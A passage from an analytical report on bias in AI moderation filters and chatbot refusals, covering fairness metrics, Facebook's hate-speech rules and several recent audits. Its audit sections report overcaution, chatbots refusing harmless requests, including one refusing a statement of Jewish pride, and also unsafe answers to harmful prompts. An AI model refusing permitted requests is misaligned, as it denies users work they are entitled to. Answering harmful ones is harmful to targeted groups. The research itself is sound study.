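Counterfactual pairs avoid some of these problems because the texts about each group are otherwise identical. Garg and colleagues call a classifier fair in this sense if swapping one identity term for another never changes its score by more than a small amount ε:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here x is the original text and x′ is any version with a swapped term. To compare systems, Garg and colleagues average |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swaps and call the result the counterfactual token fairness gap.

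Suppose the tester takes 100 of the harmless texts about gay people and changes "gay" to "deaf". Eight scores fall from 0.9 to 0.6, five rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and the other 87 stay the same. The gap is (8 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 100, or 0.049. The gap doesn't show which word the filter penalizes, because the formula ignores the direction of each change. Keeping the direction would be worse here, because the rises and falls nearly cancel out. Subtracting each new score from the original gives an average of −0.001.

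Counting the texts whose verdict changes when one word is swapped for another is clearer. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter blocks eight texts with "gay" but not with "deaf", and none with "deaf" but not with "gay". At 0.5, it blocks five texts only with "deaf".

One of Garg and colleagues' models replaced every identity term on its list with the same marker, which guarantees a gap of zero between the scores of sentences that differ only in those terms. It gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same toxicity score, 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would block both.

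Swaps can also change the meaning. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a filter should score them differently. Other swaps produce nonsense, as when "a straight line" becomes "a gay line". Some require changing more than one word. For example, "Christians go to church" should become "Jews go to temple". Garg and colleagues mainly used harmless texts of at most ten words or word parts, where swaps are more likely to make sense, but even a short text can change meaning, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

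When Garg and colleagues trained a model to give a comment almost the same score after one identity term was swapped for another, it missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught. In 27 of them, swapping the term would have changed how toxic the comment was.

A filter can also do well on template sentences but badly on real text. OpenAI trained its moderation service partly on template sentences. On a test built the same way, the service's speech suppression ratio for non-Christian religions was 0.1, but on a larger collection of mostly real comments and tweets it was 2.19. Borkan and colleagues also found more bias in real comments than in templates, which work best for exposing large errors tied to a single word.

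Word swaps hardly work for dialects, since changing "be" to "is" in "He be working late" loses the meaning that he regularly works late. To make a fair pair, someone who speaks both varieties has to rewrite the whole sentence, and even then the tone may differ. Real texts that speakers of the dialect have judged harmless are therefore essential, though they are harder to compare.

### When the labels are wrong or disputed

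If annotators share a filter's biases, they may label the harmless texts it blocks as harmful, so those errors aren't counted. This may have happened with the tweets in African American English (AAE) that Sap and colleagues studied. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 harmless AAE texts, and annotators wrongly label 80 of those 100 as harmful. The measured false positive rate is 20 ÷ 920, or about 2%, although the true rate is 10%. The other 80 blocks are counted as correct, which improves the filter's apparent record at catching abuse.

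The false positive rate also depends on how disagreement between annotators is handled. Suppose five people each judge the same 100 texts. All five call 40 of them harmless, a majority call another 30 harmless, and a majority call the last 30 harmful. If the filter blocks 2 of the first 40 texts and 12 of the next 30, the false positive rate is 5% (2 of 40) when only unanimous cases count as harmless and 20% (14 of 70) when a majority is enough. Two groups can therefore have different rates only because annotators disagree more about one of them, as they do about reclaimed slurs. Publishing the rate under both rules, with the individual votes, at least makes this visible.

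Outside labels such as age ratings can help identify harmless texts. Proebsting and colleagues treated summaries of films and television episodes as harmless if the work was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. This is sensible because a summary is rarely more harmful than the work itself. The researchers acknowledge that the method is much worse at identifying harmful texts, because an adult film can have an innocent summary.

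Many audits now use language models as annotators. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the same chatbot answers. The two sets of results agreed closely on refusals, but their correlation was only 0.36 on harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's rate of harmful answers was 1.12% and the other's was 0.11%. One of the researchers then labelled 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those counts can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge in each case, so they can't add up to more than 50.

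Testers also need to know which group each text is about. For several datasets, Proebsting and colleagues identified the group by searching for terms from Wikipedia's lists, after removing ambiguous ones such as "black". They checked this method against human labels and reported 98% accuracy for disability. But only 1.2% of the texts in that check were about disability, so a program that labeled none of them as such would have been 98.8% accurate. They should have reported how many of the texts about disability the method found.

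### Facebook and the meaning of equal treatment

Measuring inequality also requires deciding what equal treatment is. Hartmann and colleagues call hate speech a contested concept and define it as discrimination that denies its targets equal opportunities and rights. Under that definition, an insult to a powerful group may not count, so choosing the definition settles part of the dispute before anyone labels a text. Facebook's rules for its moderators and algorithms have drawn on at least two ideas of equality, and critics have judged the rules by a different one.

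In June 2017 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published leaked training slides for Facebook's moderators. According to one slide, the rules protected white men from hate speech, but not female drivers or black children. Facebook fully protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on a list. The list included race and sex but not age, so black children were not fully protected.

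The rule passes a counterfactual test for race, even though the slide looks like racial bias. Moderators would also have left up attacks on white children and deleted attacks on black men. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the current rules of Facebook's parent company, treats age as protected when it appears with another protected trait, so it covers attacks on both black and white children.

One approach is to apply the same rule to paired words. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, defended the company's old rules as consistent standards for a worldwide community. The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to rank groups by how much protection they deserve. A ranking that suits the United States may be wrong in a country where a different group holds power. Users can also check whether a company follows the rule.

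The law professor Danielle Citron objected that such rules "protect the people who least need it". The rules can also affect groups unequally because different groups write about different things. Facebook deleted the post "All white people are racist" by Didi Delgado, a Black activist, but left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, because the word "radicalized" limited the target to an unprotected subset of Muslims.

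Even this apparently simple standard depends on which words a tester pairs. Since January 2025, Meta has allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate (Fortune, 2025). It still bans the same insult when it is based on race or religion, so swapping "gay" for "Jewish" would reveal a difference in treatment that swapping "gay" for "straight" would miss.

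A company could instead accept that words differ and aim for equally low error rates across groups. This is closer to what users experience. But it requires trustworthy labels, and a company can equalize the rates by making more mistakes about the better-served group. It may also require a different blocking threshold for each group, which many people would call unequal treatment.

The public figures about Facebook don't show whether its filter had equal error rates across groups. According to a 2021 Washington Post investigation carried by the Press Herald, an internal document from April 2020 said that about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contempt and similar statements about white people and men. That share isn't an error rate, and a filter with equal error rates would also delete more insults like "men are pigs" if they are far more common than other attacks. The finding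 that the algorithm consistently failed to remove the most derogatory racist posts is better evidence of unequal errors.

GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* covers the period after Meta's 2025 rule change. The drop could mean fewer mistaken removals, more abuse left online, or that the new rules allow more.

In 2020, Facebook moved partly toward stricter protection for groups that suffer more abuse, as Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. Engineers weighted types of attack by perceived harm, so that "Gay people are disgusting" ranked above "Men are pigs". The algorithms stopped automatically deleting about 10,000 posts a day that expressed contempt for white people, men and Americans. The rules still banned these posts, and users could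 report them.

The argument for this view is based on harm. Facebook had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts, and nearly all of the ten they rated worst were attacks on minorities. White conservatives interviewed separately largely agreed. The change also helped people who describe racism, because their posts often criticize white people. One Black user had started writing "wipipo" to get past the filter.

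Critics can fairly ask who decides which groups qualify. Facebook's researchers proposed limiting most automatic deletion to attacks on five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Executives rejected this partly because it left out women and Mexicans, though an internal document also warned of a backlash from "conservative partners". Reason complained that the 2020 report gave few details to support its claim that the old system favored white users, but the 2021 investigation supplied more.

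Stricter protection also has a cost for the protected group. A company that wants to minimize total harm should block a text when

probability that it is harmful > (cost of a wrongful block) ÷ (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is as bad as blocking a harmless text, the threshold is 50%. If missing an attack is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. But lowering the threshold for texts *about* a group also blocks more of its members' own harmless speech. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise the share of attacks on deaf people that are caught from 40% to 70%, and the share of harmless texts about them that are blocked from 4% to 20%. Facebook avoided this extra blocking in 2020 by relaxing enforcement for other groups.

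The three views differ mainly on attacks, and none justifies blocking "I am gay" more often than "I am straight". A developer can therefore test harmless texts without settling the whole argument, as long as it writes down its position on the rest.

### A test procedure for a guardrail

A developer could test a guardrail, meaning the filters around a chatbot, as follows.

1. Write down what the policy forbids, which idea of equal treatment applies to attacks, and how large a gap would require a fix. Do this before seeing any results.
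2. Collect real texts like those the product will handle, including AAE, reclaimed terms and short self-descriptions. Don't find them only by searching for identity terms, which misses phrases like "same-sex marriage". Aim for at least 550 harmless texts per group, or several thousand if a gap of one point matters, and include harmful texts too.
3. Have at least five people label each text without seeing the filter's verdict. Include members of the group and speakers of the dialect, and keep every vote.
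4. Run the whole system with the settings that customers will use, including any word list. Repeat the run if the same text can get different verdicts.
5. For each group, report both error rates with confidence intervals, then the difference and the ratio between groups. Repeat this at a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold. If the filter returns scores, add the three AUCs.
6. Swap identity terms in short harmless texts, using several terms for each group, and have a person remove the swaps that change the meaning. Count the changed verdicts in each direction.
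7. Read at least 50 wrongly blocked texts per group, or all of them if there are fewer, to find out whether a word, the dialect or the subject caused the block.
8. Confirm any surprising gap on new texts. With 20 comparisons and no real gaps, about one 95% interval will exclude zero by chance. Keep some texts that nobody uses for repairs, and run the test again whenever the model, policy or threshold changes.

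## What audits of current moderation services and chatbots find

Three large audits of moderation services appeared in 2025. Proebsting and colleagues counted how often five services flagged harmless text about nine groups. Hartmann and colleagues also tested five services, three of which were in the first audit. They measured missed hate speech as well as wrongly flagged text, and looked for the words that led to the mistakes. Fasching and Lelkes gave seven systems identical sentences about 125 groups. All three audits found unequal treatment, but their results differ on which services are worst and which groups are most affected. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their test texts.

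### Comments, films and television

Proebsting and colleagues tested Perspective API, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, an early version of Llama Guard with six categories of unsafe content, and Claude with a short moderation prompt that Anthropic had published as an example. They ran two collections of text through all five systems. One held 543,859 short texts, mostly forum comments. The other held 23,722 texts closer to what a generative AI system handles: film plots, television summaries and a set of test texts released by OpenAI. The lists of films and shows date from the summer of 2024.

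OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless comments and 3% of the harmless texts in the second collection. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 20% and 6%. For Claude, the paper reports 60% and 8%, but the 60% can't be right because Claude flagged harmless comments about white people at 1.97 times its overall rate, which would be about 118%. The counts in the appendix imply an overall rate of roughly 30%.

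The table shows speech suppression ratios, which are each group's false positive rate divided by the service's overall rate. "Plots" refers to the whole second collection.

| Texts about | OpenAI, comments | OpenAI, plots | Llama Guard, comments | Llama Guard, plots | Claude, comments | Claude, plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
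| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 0.48 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.57 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Other religions | 2.19 | 4.35 | 2.05 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Disability | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

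Perspective and Google return scores, so their ratios compare median scores. Perspective's worst ratio was 1.58, for comments about LGBT people, and Google's was 3.58, for plots about non-Christian religions.

Religion is the most consistent problem. Proebsting and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for the other groups mentioned, text length, the presence of slurs and the type of collection. Text linked to a non-Christian religion still had about 3.1 times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI, 3.8 times by Claude and 5.4 times by Llama Guard.

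Some of these "wrong" flags are debatable. The researchers read 50 from each service in each collection. Of the 50 OpenAI flags they read, 42 were on comments about politics and 23 were on comments containing biased statements about a named group, such as Muslims or Mexicans. The original labellers hadn't considered those comments toxic, but another reader might. Of the 50 Claude flags, 35 were on political comments. Under Anthropic's prompt, Claude also had to block harmful misinformation and conspiracy theories, which the labels didn't cover, so it may have been following its instructions in some of these cases.

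The usual trigger in the plots was violence typical of police dramas. Claude blocked one summary that described only the killing of a call girl, witnessed by another call girl. Llama Guard's errors were stranger, since 34 of its 50 plots fitted none of the researchers' categories and mostly looked benign. Perspective gave one of its higher scores to an episode in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents.

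In services that report a category for each flag, the categories also differed by group. Text about disability was more likely than other text to trigger the self-harm category, and text about non-Christian religions was more likely to trigger the hate category. Text about LGBT people and text about straight people both tended to trigger the sexual category. A charity that sets a strict self-harm filter to protect its users may therefore unintentionally block more text about disability.

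### Why men and white people sometimes come out worst

The figure of 5.05 for men, an apparent reversal of the usual pattern, mostly reflects which texts the researchers pooled. About half of the texts about men in the second collection (384 of 784) came from OpenAI's test set, compared with 13% of the texts about women. That set is much harder to classify than the rest. The appendix's counts imply that OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless texts in it, compared with 0.3% of the shortest television summaries. Any group with many texts from OpenAI's test set will therefore look badly treated.

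Claude's ratio for men shows the same effect. It is 2.96, which is higher than Claude's worst ratio for any group in any single set in the collection. For film plots alone, OpenAI's worst ratio was 1.64, for non-Christian religions.

The way the researchers assigned texts to groups adds to the problem. They found films about men through lists of films about kings, princes, brothers and fathers, and films about women through the Bechdel test, which asks whether two named women talk about something other than a man. Films about kings probably contain more battles. The researchers assigned texts in OpenAI's test set by searching for words, and their list for men includes crude terms for the penis. The non-Christian films include films about Satanism and Voodoo. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the errors on plots to the groups themselves. The cause may not matter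 to a screenwriter whose scene the filter has blocked, but a developer needs to know whether to change how the filter treats men or how it treats battles.

The result for white people is better supported because it comes from a much larger and more uniform set of comments. Llama Guard treated comments about white and non-white people almost alike (2.33 and 2.27), so it was probably reacting to arguments about race in general. Claude flagged comments about white people noticeably more often than comments about people of other races.

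### When only the identity word changes

One of the datasets consists of Jigsaw's templates, short phrases such as "hug gay" and "hug male" that isolate the effect of the identity term. The percentages below are calculated from the published ratios and counts.

| Harmless template phrases about | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT people | 1% | 25% | 4% |
| Straight people | 0.5% | 12% | 4% |
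| White people | 0% | 32% | 33% |
| Non-white people | 0% | 49% | 5% |
| Non-Christian religions | 0.03% | 20% | 5% |
| Disability | 0% | 5% | 6% |

OpenAI has the worst ratio of the three for LGBT people, blocking phrases about them at 3.59 times its overall rate, compared with 0.89 times for Llama Guard. But OpenAI's service blocked only 79 of about 7,600 phrases in total, while Llama Guard blocked a quarter of them. OpenAI's training on similar phrases explains the near-zero rates in its column, but it didn't quite remove the errors on "gay" and "straight".

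Claude's 33% figure for white people may not indicate bias, since swapping one identity word for another sometimes changes a sentence's meaning. For example, one of the templates is "Being gay is great", and "Being white is great" sounds like a white nationalist slogan.

OpenAI's moderation service did well on template sentences that mention non-Christian religions but badly on comments that mention them, so the problem must come mainly from what people write around the identity word. Adding more template sentences to the training data would do little to fix it.

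### Hate speech caught and missed

Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They ran the main tests in March and April 2024, repeated them that summer, and got consistent results. According to their documentation, Google's service used a model from August 2023 built on its PaLM 2 language model, and OpenAI's used text-moderation-001, from March 2023. The providers of the other three services didn't say which model they were running.

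The audit used four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments contains long forum comments, HateXplain contains short and mostly explicit posts, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts with implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written texts.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts blocked | HateXplain: harmless texts blocked | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
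|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 10.3% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 8.9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 55.0% |

No service did well on every dataset. On HateXplain, even the best one blocked two fifths of the harmless posts. OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the hateful posts in SBIC. Hartmann and colleagues give OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, which would make it the best of the five at catching coded hate there. But they also give an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which together imply that it missed about 54%.

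Thresholds explain part of the failure. Perspective scored a random hateful ToxiGen statement above a random harmless one 83% of the time and blocked hardly any of the harmless ones. A website could therefore have lowered the threshold and caught many more hateful statements, with a modest increase in the number of harmless ones blocked.

### Google's 99%

Google's service had the most extreme result in the audit, with false positive rates of up to 99% on ToxiGen statements about Jews and disabled people. Of 400 statements about Jews, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it barely distinguished harmful statements from harmless ones.

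The number may reflect how Hartmann and colleagues read the output of Google's service as much as how the service performs. The service scores topics as well as abuse, and its categories include health, religion and belief, finance, and firearms. The researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them, but they don't list which ones they kept. If they kept the topic scores, a harmless remark about a synagogue would count as hate speech because it is about religion.

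Several details fit this explanation, which Hartmann and colleagues don't discuss. On a scale where 50% is chance, Google's service scored 41% for disability, 49% for Jews and 50% for Muslims, the groups whose mention raises a health or religion score. It scored between 73% and 76% for women, Asians and Latinos. The words that contributed most to its false positives included "tax", "weapon" and "drunk", which have more to do with finance, firearms and drugs than with hate. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" didn't change Google's scores much. Hartmann and colleagues found that hard to reconcile with the high error rates, but it makes sense if both words raise the religion score.

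However, the researchers report that Google's false positive rate stayed high in several configurations, so topic scores may not fully explain it. Topic scores may also have affected Google's result in the other audit. Proebsting and colleagues also used the highest score in any category, and they found that Google tended to flag disability under "Health" and non-Christian religions under "Religion & Belief". A customer who blocks everything with a high score in any category will get these errors in practice, and Google gives little guidance on how to avoid them. Its documentation tells customers not to depend on the scores "for reliability or accuracy".

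### Which words drive the mistakes

To find out why the services fail, Hartmann and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide a score among the words of a text. The method hides words in different combinations and averages how much the score changes when each word reappears. Suppose a filter scores "gay wedding" at 0.7, "gay" alone at 0.6, "wedding" alone at 0.1, and the text with both words hidden at 0.1. Revealing "gay" adds 0.5 when "wedding" is hidden and 0.6 when it is visible, so on average "gay" contributes 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.05 for "wedding".

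For OpenAI's service, the five words that contributed most to false positives on ToxiGen were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were identity terms. Measuring each word's contribution takes so many queries that the researchers did it only for texts the services had got wrong. The results therefore don't show how often the same words helped a service reach the right answer.

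Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by type. These are the shares for the main types:

| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of hateful views or events | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur or swear word used without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
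| Reply to someone else's hate speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Dialect, such as AAE | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Hateful after all, or unclear | 13% | 20% | 11% | 23% | 24% |

The shares don't measure how often each type of text gets blocked, because they also depend on how common that type is in the datasets. The low figure for dialect is therefore not evidence that African American English (AAE) is rarely blocked. The last row matters for every other number in the audit because it covers false positives that the researchers wouldn't confidently call mistakes, which make up nearly a quarter of the total for both OpenAI and Perspective.

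Moderation services that block harmless text also miss hate speech. One ToxiGen statement claims that people's worth is linked to the melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and doesn't name a group. Coded hate of this kind made up between 19% and 28% of the misses that researchers read. Newly invented names for the targets of hate accounted for 15% of Amazon's misses. Words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered scores, so insults written in a cheerful tone could pass. A filter that relies heavily on identity words will tend to block harmless text, such as a gay man introducing himself, and miss hate speech that avoids those words.

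Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms using 34 pairs. LGBTQ terms raised the score in every service and in both sets of sentences, but Latino terms usually scored lower than their white counterparts. "Being Asian is fun" scored an average of 0.21 across the services, while "Being White is fun" scored 0.33. This audit, too, found that "white" isn't a neutral word for filters, although Hartmann and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a bias against minorities.

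### The same insults in seven systems

In 2023, the researcher David Rozado ran an early test of unequal protection by giving OpenAI's moderation service the same negative statements about different groups. The service flagged statements about women more readily than those about men, and statements about liberals more readily than those about conservatives. Fasching and Lelkes ran a similar test on a far larger scale and compared several companies.

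They combined "all" or "some" with a group, an insult and sometimes a call to action, which gave 7,668 hateful sentences for each of the 125 groups. They sent these to the moderation services of OpenAI (omni-moderation-latest) and Mistral (based on its 8B model of October 2024), to Perspective, and to four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 24.11. The prompt asked the general-purpose models for a rating from 1 to 10 and a verdict on whether to flag the text. These are average scores for identical insults, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

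| System | About Christians | About "woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

Mistral's service gave nearly everything a very high score, so it treated Christians and "woke" people almost alike. OpenAI's average score nearly doubled when the target was Christians. That difference may be justified, since most hate speech policies protect religion but not being "woke". The systems agreed most about insults based on sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about groups defined by education, class or an interest such as animal rights, on which policies also differ most.

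Thresholds also varied by group. For each general-purpose model, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score above which the model is more likely than not to flag a sentence. In Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians, 0.5 for sentences about Asians and above 0.6 for sentences with slurs against Black people, so the same score could lead to a flag for one group but not another. In Claude and GPT-4o, the estimate fell to nearly zero for the worst slurs. This estimate is hard to interpret because a model that flags almost every sentence with a slur leaves hardly any unflagged ones from which to estimate a threshold.

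The two dedicated services used one threshold for all groups. Proebsting and colleagues independently found the same value for OpenAI's hate category, 0.40, as well as thresholds of 0.58 for violence and about 0.11 for hateful threats. Fasching and Lelkes point out that a uniform threshold doesn't make a service fair, because the scores already differ by group.

The audit also included 318,750 positive sentences. Most systems gave the ones without slurs an average score below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. These are average scores, although Fasching and Lelkes call them false positive rates. An average of 0.1 could mean that Mistral's service blocked a tenth of the sentences, or that it gave every sentence a low score and blocked none. Some of the positive sentences also weren't harmless. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above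 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03, and many websites would prefer Mistral's result.

It is hard to know which of these differences reach ordinary users. Fasching notes in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that Facebook, Instagram and X don't say which models they use, though he thinks it "highly likely" that they use or are considering systems like these.

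### Refusals that depend on the group

Refusals have to be judged differently, because refusing a harmful request protects the group it targets. The failure is a low refusal rate when requests are harmful and a high one when they are harmless.

The earliest research on unequal refusals studied the effect of the user's identity. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users and found that it refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. Refusals also varied with the user's favourite football team.

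In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) varied the group that a request targets. They turned 800 harmful prompts into templates, such as a request for an essay on why some group shouldn't hold important jobs in technology. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template, which gave 32,800 prompts. They sent these to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini both with and without its safety filter.

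All the models protected some groups better than others. They refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and Mexicans ranked among the three most protected nationalities in every model. Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists got the least protection. Most models also refused more often for transgender people than for men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. When a request combined groups, the refusal rate usually moved towards that of the better-protected one. For example, the models refused requests to insult American transgender women more often than requests to insult Americans.

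These results show gaps in protection rather than over-blocking. If a model refuses to insult Mexicans but will insult the French, the obvious fix is for it to refuse both. The study also suggests that safety training teaches models about particular groups more than it teaches a general rule against insulting people for what they are.

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight chat models, which anyone can download, and collected over 7.1 million answers. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench, which combines prompts that look riskier than they are with some that are harmful.

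| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of accepting harmful ones. Qwen had low rates of both errors, and Airavata, a model for Indian users, had high rates of both. This is encouraging because it means a developer can reduce needless refusals without automatically accepting more harm.

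The results by group are less clear. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jews and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B responded to a statement of pride in being Jewish by saying that it couldn't provide a discriminatory response. ToxiGen consists of statements, not requests, so it's unclear what the user wants. That may increase refusals, but it doesn't explain why the rate for prompts about Jews was about twice the overall rate.

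Al Hasan and Biswas's numbers only partly support their conclusion that models protect racial and religious groups well and disabled people poorly. The clearest support comes from Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of harmful prompts about mental disability. But Llama-3.1-8B had higher unsafe rates for women (0.20%) and Jews (0.19%) than for most groups, and DeepSeek-R1-7B's highest rate on ToxiGen was also for Jews. Differences of a tenth of a percentage point mean little here, since the two language models that judged the answers differed by a full point on Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate.

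### Where the audits agree and conflict

The best-supported finding is that the word "gay" still raises scores. Proebsting and colleagues found this in the templates, and Hartmann and colleagues found it in both the templates and real posts. In 2026, Becker and colleagues again found false positives for text about gay people. The share of harmless phrases blocked ranges from 1% to a quarter.

The findings on religion are nearly as consistent. Both audits of false positives found problems with text about Muslims or Jews, and Llama's refusals fit the pattern. Amazon's moderation service reacted to the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" themselves in harmless sentences, while OpenAI's seems to react to the discussions in which people use them.

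The audits disagree most about Perspective. Proebsting and colleagues call it the fairest service and credit Jigsaw's long work on bias. But 82% of their short texts were forum comments that Jigsaw had released, and Jigsaw's templates made up most of the rest, which gave Perspective something of an advantage. In the other audit, it blocked 3.3% of harmless texts from Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, and 42.3% of those from HateXplain. Perspective's low ratios in Proebsting and colleagues' audit also compare median scores, which can hide unequal blocking. Perspective may be the fairest service, but this evidence can't establish that.

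Audits of OpenAI's moderation service have produced mixed results, probably because it was trained on templates. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words, it looked the least biased of five services, and it gave very low scores to positive sentences. But Proebsting and colleagues found that it had some of the largest disparities of all on longer, messier texts.

Whether white people or minorities fare worse depends partly on the comparison. Proebsting and colleagues compared each group with all text, so two groups on opposite sides of an argument can both fare worse than average. Hartmann and colleagues compared minorities with majorities, so they could not find that both fare badly. The audits' results on text length also seem to conflict. In one, nearly every service was more likely to wrongly flag longer texts, while in the other, the dataset with the longest texts produced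 some of the best results. The second result is weak evidence about length because the datasets differ in many other ways.

### How old the tested systems are

Companies have since replaced many of these systems, and Perspective is about to close. Microsoft now offers Content Safety in place of Content Moderator, which Hartmann and colleagues tested, and OpenAI's omni-moderation model is newer than the one in that audit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer chatbots than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. No model named in the May 2026 audit is newer than early 2025. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs covers Llama Guard 3, but most of its other models are just as old.

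Vague version labels make the problem worse. A name like "omni-moderation-latest" refers to whichever model OpenAI is running at the time, so a researcher who repeats the test next year may get a different model under the same name. Three of the five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit gave no model version.

Some evidence suggests that audit results for older models carry over to newer ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family behave alike across generations. On ToxiGen, Llama-2-7B refused 6.6% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6%, while refusal rates for Qwen models stayed low. The comparison covers only a few generations, and the differences between families weren't statistically significant. A developer choosing a filter can use these audits to decide which groups and kinds of text to test, but should measure the error rates again on the version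 it plans to use.

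## How filters can be repaired, and at what cost

Developers can repair unequal blocking at any stage, from the word list to the appeals process. Some repairs help a filter tell harmless text from abuse. Others only make it block less, which also lets more attacks through, often on the groups the repair was meant to help. Developers therefore have to measure how much harmless text the filter blocks and how much abuse it misses, before and after each change.

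### Word lists

The easiest repair is to review the blocklist by hand. For each identity term, a reviewer lists the matching terms for other groups, adds plurals and other forms, and runs them all through the filter. This would have shown that Google's advertising tool treated "Muslim fashion" and "Christian fashion" differently. But Google removed the difference by blocking both, so the reviewer also has to ask whether each word belongs on the list. One test is how often texts containing the word are harmful. In the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues studied, 28% of those mentioning gay people were toxic, so a list that blocked them all would be wrong about the other 72%.

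A filter that lists phrases instead of single words wrongly blocks much less text. The entry "kill all immigrants", for example, doesn't block ordinary mentions of immigrants. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation service, includes two examples that this entry would get wrong. The entry would block "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" but miss "I want to klll all immigrants", where "kill" is misspelled.

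A company can also use a more expensive model to check only the texts that match a word list, instead of blocking every match. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9% of replies that argued against hate speech and missed 20% of hateful statements. If 1,000 texts matched the list and 900 of them were harmless, a second check by GPT-4 at those error rates would clear about 820 of the harmless texts and let through 20 of the 100 hateful ones.

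Publishing the list would let outsiders review it. A record of who added each entry, when and why would also make it easier to remove entries added over a scandal that has since passed. Harassers could use a public list to avoid blocked words, but they can already find those words by trial and error. A company worried about this could show the list only to auditors and affected groups. The Markup's two snapshots of Google's tool are the nearest thing to a before-and-after measurement of a revised list, and they showed more blocking after the revision.

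### Adding harmless examples

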